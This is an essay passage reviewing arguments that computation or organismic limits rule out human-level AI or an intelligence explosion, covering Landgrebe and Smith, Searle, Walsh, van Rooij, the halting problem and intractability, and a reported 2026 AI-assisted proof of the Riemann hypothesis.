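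Jaeger and other colleagues developed the argument in *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024). They point out that an organism has to work out what matters before it can apply any rules. A hungry animal in a forest is surrounded by countless facts, most of them irrelevant, and nobody has given it a well-defined problem to solve. They argue that things matter to organisms because organisms must keep rebuilding themselves to stay alive. In their view, no set of rules can completely capture this process, so agency and cognition are not forms of computation.

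People can supply a machine's goal, even if nothing matters to the machine in the way that food matters to an animal. The machine then has to work out only what is relevant to that goal. A programmer who asks an AI system to fix a fault does not tell it which of several thousand files to read. The system has learned from examples which details tend to be useful, even though nobody could write down a complete rule for this.

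### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the most ambitious claim of any of these critics. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that human-level AI is impossible, like a perpetual motion machine. They accept that brains obey the laws of physics, but argue that brains are complex systems, like the weather or turbulent water, and that for mathematical reasons nobody can model such systems well enough to predict them. A second edition, published in 2025 after chatbots had become common, defends the same conclusion.

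Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, reconstructs their case as two arguments. The Coping Argument concerns the world around people:

1. No computer can model certain complex systems well enough to make reliable predictions about them.
2. People cope with the world.
3. If brains were computers, people could cope only by modelling some of these systems well.
4. Therefore, brains are not computers.

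Simon grants the premise about complex systems for the sake of argument, but replies that "cope" has two meanings. If coping means doing as well as someone with an accurate model, people do not cope, as when investors fail to see crashes coming. If it means getting by, a computer can do that too, using rough models that are often useful.

Weather forecasting supports this reply. Nobody can predict the weather months ahead, but forecasts for the next few days are good enough to plan a harvest. In 2024 Google DeepMind introduced GenCast, which learned from records of past weather. In a test of forecasts up to 15 days ahead, it was more accurate than the leading conventional system on 97 per cent of measures.

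The Emulation Argument concerns the brain itself:

1. No computer can model certain complex systems well enough to make reliable predictions about them.
2. The brain is one of these systems.
3. If no computer can model the brain this well, no computer can emulate it closely enough for whole-brain emulation.
4. If no computer can emulate the brain, brains are not computers.
5. Therefore, brains are not computers.

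Simon's reply distinguishes between emulating a particular brain and emulating a type of brain. If the emulation only has to work as human brains generally do, it need not predict any individual brain, so the premise linking modelling to emulation is false. If it has to match one brain exactly, it may well be impossible, but this would not show that brains are not computers. Simon calls this the Argument from Synthetic Music. A synthesiser can produce convincing trumpet music without predicting every movement of air inside a particular trumpet.

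A system can also follow simple, computable rules and still be impossible to predict in practice. Copeland and Shagrir describe an imaginary particle that bounces between mirrors in a square, where any error in measuring its position doubles with each round. If the square were one metre wide, an observer would have to measure the particle's starting position to within less than the width of a proton to predict even roughly where it will be after 50 rounds. But a simulated particle would bounce around in the same general way as the real one. If brains are unpredictable for this reason, an emulation would soon diverge from the original without becoming any less intelligent.

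Landgrebe and Smith anticipate the objection that someone will find a better way to model complex systems. They reply that this would take a mathematical discovery even more far-reaching than calculus, and that no proposal for one is in sight. This is a serious answer to anyone who wants to predict a brain exactly, but it has less force against Simon, who does not ask for that.

### Consciousness

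Several of these critics also care about whether machines could be conscious, which is a different question from what machines can do. Chalmers distinguishes simulating the brain's behaviour from producing conscious experience and from explaining that experience. A computer might be enough to simulate the behaviour but not to produce or explain the experience.

In Searle's best-known argument, from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules. He receives questions in Chinese and follows the rules to write answers so good that people outside think he is fluent. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He thought that brains produce minds through their biology, and that a simulated brain would not think, just as a simulated stomach would not digest a pizza. The neuroscientist Anil Seth also connects consciousness to life. He argues that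 experience grows out of the brain's constant predictions about the state of the body, which help keep the body alive, so computation alone is unlikely to produce it.

These views do not affect Good's argument, but they conflict with forecasts that people will survive by uploading their minds. If Searle or Seth is right, an upload could talk fondly about its childhood without experiencing anything, and the original person would not have survived.

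### From organisms to predictions about AI

Even if the critics are right that no computer can simulate an organism, machines might still match what organisms do. A motorboat can overtake a swimming tuna, even though nobody can calculate the exact motion of the water behind the fish. To rule out an intelligence explosion, a critic also has to show that some task essential to technological progress can be done only the way organisms do it.

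Rosen's argument contains no such claim. Penrose comes closer to making it, because he thinks that mathematics requires conscious understanding and that no machine can have such understanding. Machines now do advanced mathematics, so either they understand it or understanding is less necessary than he thought.

Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, also argues that computers cannot understand anything, and that this is why AI systems make mistakes and cannot apply what they know in one field to another. He saw "almost no progress" on this ability after seventy years. Since then, developers have built single models that write software, discuss medical symptoms and translate poetry. These models still make mistakes, some of them strange, but it is no longer accurate to describe them as generally unable to move between fields.

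Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman concluded that only organisms can exploit new affordances, or new uses for things, so general intelligence is out of reach of AI as researchers now pursue it. Their prediction is hard to test, because a defender can always say that a machine's new idea was implicit in its training data. It has held up better for robots, which still struggle in unfamiliar homes, than for AI doing work on a computer.

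Landgrebe and Smith make the most direct attempt to close the gap. They claim that emulating the human nervous system is the only way to build a machine as intelligent as a person, and they argue against the alternatives. If they are right, human-level AI is impossible if emulation is. They also argue that a singularity would require a machine that can design a more intelligent one. At first, they argue, this machine would need to persuade people to help it achieve a series of very complicated goals, and they think only a machine with human-level intelligence could do this.

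Some of their predictions are specific enough to check. In one chapter they argue that machines will not master human language and that conversation machines are "doomed to fail". In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and an AI model at the same time, then say which was the person. Participants judged GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play a humanlike character, to be the person 73 per cent of the time. A long friendship would be a harder test than a five-minute chat, but failure at conversation no longer looks inevitable.

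In another 2025 study, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponents, it was the more persuasive debater in 64 per cent of the debates that were not ties.

Landgrebe and Smith also predicted that no machine would ever match even vertebrates such as crows in general cognitive performance. They are still right if this means surviving in the wild. A crow can find food, avoid hawks and raise its young without technical support, and no robot can do anything comparable. But the prediction has fared badly for intellectual work, since AI systems now complete long programming tasks and help to design their successors.

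No one built these systems by emulating a nervous system. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the systems are not as intelligent as people, which is true in some respects. But if the systems' work on their successors requires human-level intelligence, emulation is not the only way to achieve it. If that work does not require it, a singularity may not either.

People still choose the research goals, however. Jaeger and his colleagues would expect this, because they think only living things can decide what matters. If they are right, choosing goals will remain a bottleneck of the kind the economists describe, and AI research could speed up without becoming a runaway process.

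## Whether every problem can be solved by computation

The computation premise is that people can state every problem as a computation and that a machine can then solve it. Both claims are false. Forecasters need to know whether any problem that machines cannot solve is an obstacle to building better machines.

### The halting problem

Computer scientists now call Turing's undecidable problem, whether a program will stop or run forever, the halting problem. In its modern form, the proof that no program can solve it takes a few lines. Suppose that a program H can do so for any program and any input. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D:

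1. D reads the text of a program P.
2. D uses H to find out whether P would stop after reading its own text.
3. If P would stop, D enters an endless loop. If P would run forever, D stops.

The programmer now runs D on D's own text. D runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so no program can always predict correctly whether a program will stop.

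The proof does not depend on speed or memory, so faster computers will not help. But it assumes that H is right about every program, so a tool that sometimes returns "don't know" avoids the contradiction. In 2006 researchers at Microsoft built such a tool, called Terminator, which could prove that routines in many Windows device drivers always finish.

People, like Terminator, cannot always tell whether a program will stop, unless Lucas and Penrose are right that human insight is not bound by Gödel's theorem. Anyone can see that a loop that counts to ten will stop. It is much harder to say whether a program will stop if it searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach suggested in 1742 that there is no such number, and generations of mathematicians have failed to prove or disprove it.

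### Problems that take too long

A machine can solve some problems in principle but would take impossibly long. Suppose a courier who lives in one of 20 cities has to visit the other 19 and return home by the shortest route. There are 19 choices for the first stop, 18 for the next and so on. Counting each round trip and its reverse as one route gives 19!/2, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, routes. A computer that measured 10¹⁸ routes a second would measure them all in less than a tenth of a second.

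With 60 cities there are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ routes, and the same computer would need 2 × 10⁵⁴ years to measure them all, more than 10⁴⁴ times the age of the universe. If computers doubled in speed every year, it would be about 180 years before a computer could measure all the routes within a year. Each extra city would add another six years.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Toby Walsh (2016), an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expects machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years but doubts that their intelligence will then grow exponentially. As one of several arguments, he argues that even exponential improvement would not keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster, and that no amount of improvement would make undecidable problems decidable.

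Walsh accepts that much of this theory is about the worst case, and that AI often uses heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work. For example, a program can solve the courier's problem without measuring every route, because it can rule out huge numbers of them at once. In 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no route was shorter. For ordinary distances, a method that Nicos Christofides published in 1976 quickly finds a route that is never more than 50 per cent longer than the best one.

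But Walsh adds that heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some classes of problems well. A version of the courier's problem is an example. If the courier wants the cheapest trip instead of the shortest, and fares can be set arbitrarily, theorists believe that no fast method can guarantee a trip within even a thousand times the lowest cost.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had independently made many of Walsh's arguments, but he considers a singularity more likely than Walsh does. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), he agrees that undecidable problems will stay undecidable, but replies that a machine does not have to solve them to count as superintelligent, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. This is a good answer because an intelligence explosion does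 not depend on solving undecidable problems.

He is less convincing when he suggests that quantum computers, or machines that nobody has invented yet, could avoid most of the limits of complexity. The best general method of quantum search needs roughly as many steps as the square root of the number of possibilities. For 60 cities that is about 8 × 10³⁹ steps, which would take some 19,000 times the age of the universe at 10¹⁸ steps a second. Better mathematics has shortened the courier's calculation far more than quantum search would.

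### How firm the limits are

Undecidability has been proved, but most claims of intractability rest on assumptions. The most important is that P does not equal NP, which means that a computer cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most experts expect this to be true. If it is false, there is a way to find the courier's shortest route that counts as fast in theory, although it might still be too slow to use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that in late November 2026 traders on a betting market gave a better than even chance that someone would settle the P versus NP question before 2028, up from 5 per cent a week earlier.

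In October 2026 an assumption of this kind turned out to be false. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The best known methods took about n² steps, and according to the 3SUM hypothesis no method could achieve a smaller exponent. Theorists had relied on the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard too. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted the hypothesis in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), simplifying and strengthening a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced. Their method takes about n^1.9992 steps.

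In practice this gain is tiny. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2 per cent smaller than n², and the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the new exponent to halve the work. So although an AI system helped to remove a supposed limit on computing, the result makes computers hardly any faster.

Intractable problems also occur in AI research. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it can be intractable to find settings that make a three-neuron network fit all its training examples. Developers still train networks with many billions of settings, because they need settings that work well, not the best possible ones. Walsh's argument would seriously weaken a forecast if progress in AI came to depend on a task with no good approximate solution, but he does not name such a task.

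### A proof about learning from people

A group led by Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, claims to have found such a task in learning. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that nobody can create a humanlike mind by training a program on examples of human behaviour, because the training would take an astronomical amount of time. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation and that a suitable program exists, but they argue that engineers have no practical way to find it.

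They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has an unlimited supply of perfect data. Each item pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Dr Ingenia can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet, and has to find a program A that fits into the available memory and satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that a person might show in that situation. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. If 2 behaviours out of 10 would be humanlike, a guess is right 20 per cent of the time. A has to beat the rate for guessing by a margin, ε(n), which can be very small and can shrink gradually as n, the length of a situation's description, increases. The learning method is also allowed to fail most of the time.

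This seems an easy target, but van Rooij and her colleagues argue that no fast method can hit it:

1. Suppose that a fast method can solve Dr Ingenia's problem.
2. Take a source of yes-or-no data for which one of two things is true. Either a short program predicts every answer correctly, or no short program does appreciably better than tossing a coin.
3. Run the learning method on these data several times, and test the resulting programs on fresh data. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists. If it does not, there is none.
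4. This procedure would be fast. But Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that, on standard assumptions, no fast procedure can tell the two cases apart.
5. Therefore, no fast method can solve Dr Ingenia's problem.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems humanlike until somebody tests it rigorously. They also argue that engineers cannot avoid the problem by building a mind one ability at a time. If engineers could do that and then quickly fit the abilities together, they would have a fast method for building the whole mind.

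Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the third step. The proof assumes a method that can learn from data about human behaviour, but then applies it to data that may have nothing to do with people. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on those data. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn from every possible source of data, which computer scientists already knew.

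To show that the reasoning is flawed, Guerzhoy applies it to photographs instead of human behaviour. It would then prove that no program can learn to sort the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known collection, although programs have done this since 2012. It would even prove that no program can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and people who write English rarely produce random strings of letters. A learner can exploit such regularities if its design suits them, much as image-recognition networks benefit from a design suited to pictures. Children learn to behave like people from far fewer examples than any chatbot, presumably because their brains evolved to suit the task.

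Guerzhoy does not think the proof can be repaired by pointing out that people can follow any algorithm, including ones whose results are impossible to learn. For example, no program could learn to predict the coded text a spy produces with a secret random key, but predicting it without the key is not an interesting test of humanlike intelligence. People can also do very few complicated algorithms in their heads. If they work on paper and the data include the paper, the program's task becomes easier.

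Van Rooij and her colleagues also argue that the real task must be even harder, since they gave Dr Ingenia perfect data. But they also made Dr Ingenia's task harder by requiring a method that works on any data. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that machines can learn human cognition quickly, and the problem may be intractable, since no mathematical proof has ruled that out.

Even a successful proof would have a limited effect on forecasts of a singularity, because it would concern behaving like a person, and a machine can do AI research without behaving like a human researcher. Van Rooij and her colleagues extend their conclusion to abilities such as reasoning and problem-solving, arguing that people can apply these to an unlimited range of situations. But improving a training method does not require being able to reason about everything that people reason about.

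### Questions that thinking alone does not settle

Some problems are difficult to solve by computation because people cannot agree on how to state them. In 1973 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber gave the example of poverty. People may see it as a lack of income, a lack of skills or a weakness in the national economy, and each description suggests a different remedy. A computer could estimate how each remedy would affect wages, but it could not calculate which description is right. Such problems are counterexamples to the claim that people can state every problem as a computation. They do not give people an advantage over machines, though, because people do not calculate the answers either, but argue, vote and compromise.

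Other problems can be stated clearly, but tiny errors in measurement ruin the answer. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that the orbits of the inner planets are chaotic. An error in the Earth's position grows roughly tenfold every ten million years, so an error of 15 metres today becomes 150 million kilometres, the distance to the Sun, after 100 million years. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 30 million years. Greater intelligence would not help much with such a forecast, but designing a better machine doesn't require one.

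The need for experiments is a more practical limit. Kelly, who had also criticised Kurzweil's chart of milestones, coined the word "thinkism" in a 2008 essay for the mistaken belief that greater intelligence is enough to solve problems. He was responding to the hope that a superhuman AI would quickly work out how to stop ageing. Kelly argued that it could not do so from existing knowledge, which lacks the necessary facts about cells and bodies. Finding those facts requires experiments, and cells take time to grow. Simulations may be faster, but researchers still have to check them against real cells.

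Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, starts from a similar observation in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He lists factors that limit how much more gets done when more intelligence is available, such as slow physical processes, missing data, chaotic systems, laws and customs that restrict what people can do, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for instance, are already very clever, and their main limitation is a lack of data from larger accelerators.

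Amodei is nevertheless much more optimistic than Kelly, because he expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits. An AI system might design experiments that reveal more, or replace slow tests on animals with quicker ones on cells. He guesses that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. That is about a tenfold speed-up, even though he imagines millions of AI systems that each think faster than a person.

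Kelly and Amodei agree that experiments are necessary but disagree about how many an intelligent machine would need. Protein design gives some idea of the number. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins that bind to chosen targets, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and select candidates. According to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*, about 11 per cent of the designs bound to their targets in the laboratory.

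The other 89 per cent did not bind, and the models could not rule them out beforehand. Kelly is right to that extent. But if each design has an 11 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, a laboratory that tests 26 of them has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that binds. A team can test 26 proteins in one batch, though the drug trials that would have to follow take much longer.

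Manufacturing also limits the pace of progress. The engineer George Hotz notes in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026) that making a chip takes three months even though people are hardly involved. If designing a chip took another nine months, a machine that could design one instantly would shorten the cycle from a year to three months, but further thinking would not shorten it any more. This delay matters less to a forecast about software, which can run on existing chips, than to a forecast of runaway progress in all technology.

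### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics requires no experiments, so it is a good test of how far thinking alone can go. The theory of computation might suggest that machines would do badly at it. Turing and Church each proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. Even finding a proof of limited length is intractable in the worst case if P ≠ NP, although checking a finished proof is quick.

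The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The zeros of the zeta function (the points where it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

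On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They confirmed that the library states the hypothesis correctly, that Alpöge's files compile without errors, and that the theorem he proved is exactly the one in the library. They also ran the proof through several independent checking programs, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a false argument.

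Nobody yet understands the whole proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) repeated the computer checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors. He later confirmed a version with only 76,000 lines. But his attempt to explain the argument in ordinary mathematical language, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November, still relied on thirteen statements that he had not proved in that form. Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true but don't fully understand why.

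Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is consistent with this theorem because it settles only one case of the halting problem, which did not require a general method. It shows that a program that searches for an exception to the hypothesis, and stops if it finds one, will run forever.

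Alpöge contributed a good deal himself. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, he says he had them combine two ideas from a simpler setting and then guided Claude to the right comparison with the real problem. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's argument for an easier version of the hypothesis. Stepanov's method relies on counting repeated roots, which have no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated them by linking theta lifts, constructions from another part of number theory. Claude proposed a chain of √X theta lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X. Alpöge expected that suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

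### Fokas's example

The proof also settles a problem that Fokas had used to illustrate what AI lacks. He objects to the physicist Max Tegmark's definition of intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals. In Fokas's view, creative people start with a vague idea rather than a set goal, and the further an unexpected result lies from that idea, the more creative they are. He thinks they reach such results largely through unconscious associations between subjects that nobody had thought of connecting.

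Fokas contrasts two pieces of his own work. In one, he wanted to calculate the electric currents in a brain from measurements on the scalp. This required the values of a particular function, which a small neural network could learn to compute. The other was on the Lindelöf hypothesis, the conjecture that at height t on the same vertical line, the zeta function grows more slowly than t^ε for every positive ε, however small. He did not prove this, but he found a new identity for the zeta function that offered a fresh approach. He had not been looking for the identity, which came from a vague idea about placing the function in a larger mathematical framework.

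The Lindelöf hypothesis is now proved too, because mathematicians have known for more than a century that it follows from the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who thought that hypothesis was beyond the reach of AI was wrong. But Fokas was describing how he found his identity, and the new proof does not contradict that. The proof is not evidence that a machine can create something without a set goal, because the Riemann hypothesis is about as definite a goal as mathematics can offer. It is also not evidence that Claude could have succeeded alone, since a mathematician directed the early part of the work.

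An earlier result is closer to a counterexample. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Its first 650 ideas failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, while he sent little more than encouragement. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous record of 41.6 per cent.

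The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that there was no path from such methods to the hypothesis itself. Even a figure of 100 per cent would not be enough, since a tiny minority of the infinitely many zeros could still be exceptions. But the result does not have to lead to a proof to count as an answer to Fokas, because Claude found something nobody had asked for while looking for something else. Fokas could reply that Claude did not go far beyond what it was given, because it combined published work on closely related questions and Sumner had still chosen the subject. That objection is harder to make against the chain of theta lifts, which connected ideas that specialists had kept apart, but there the goal was fixed from the start.

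Unplanned discoveries happen in AI research. OpenAI researchers Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards once accidentally left some small networks training for days instead of hours. The networks had seemed unable to learn to add, but after the extra training they suddenly could. A machine that runs thousands of experiments will have many accidents like this, but to benefit from them it must also identify which ones matter.

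### Tasks without a proof checker

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI found that recent models had trouble picking out the most important findings on research tasks. It gave six models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models also reused existing ideas and settled for their first attempt. They preferred their own work to better work by people.

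These results came out three days before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The contrast is probably because a computer can check a proof, so a model can practise on millions of problems and learn from every failure. No program can reliably detect when a report has missed the main point. Williams suggests that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and imagines an AI that can solve such problems but struggles to plan a wedding.

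In a more alarming post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. He is right about part of the work of improving AI. A company can measure whether a new training method reaches the same score with less computing, and a model can practise on that almost as it practises on proofs. The rest of the work, such as deciding what a set of results means and what to try next, is more like Epoch AI's tasks.

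Epoch AI's employees do all of those tasks as part of their jobs, so none of them is undecidable or intractable. The gap between today's models and those employees is therefore not due to a limit on computation, and a forecaster cannot use Turing's theorem to predict how long the gap will last.
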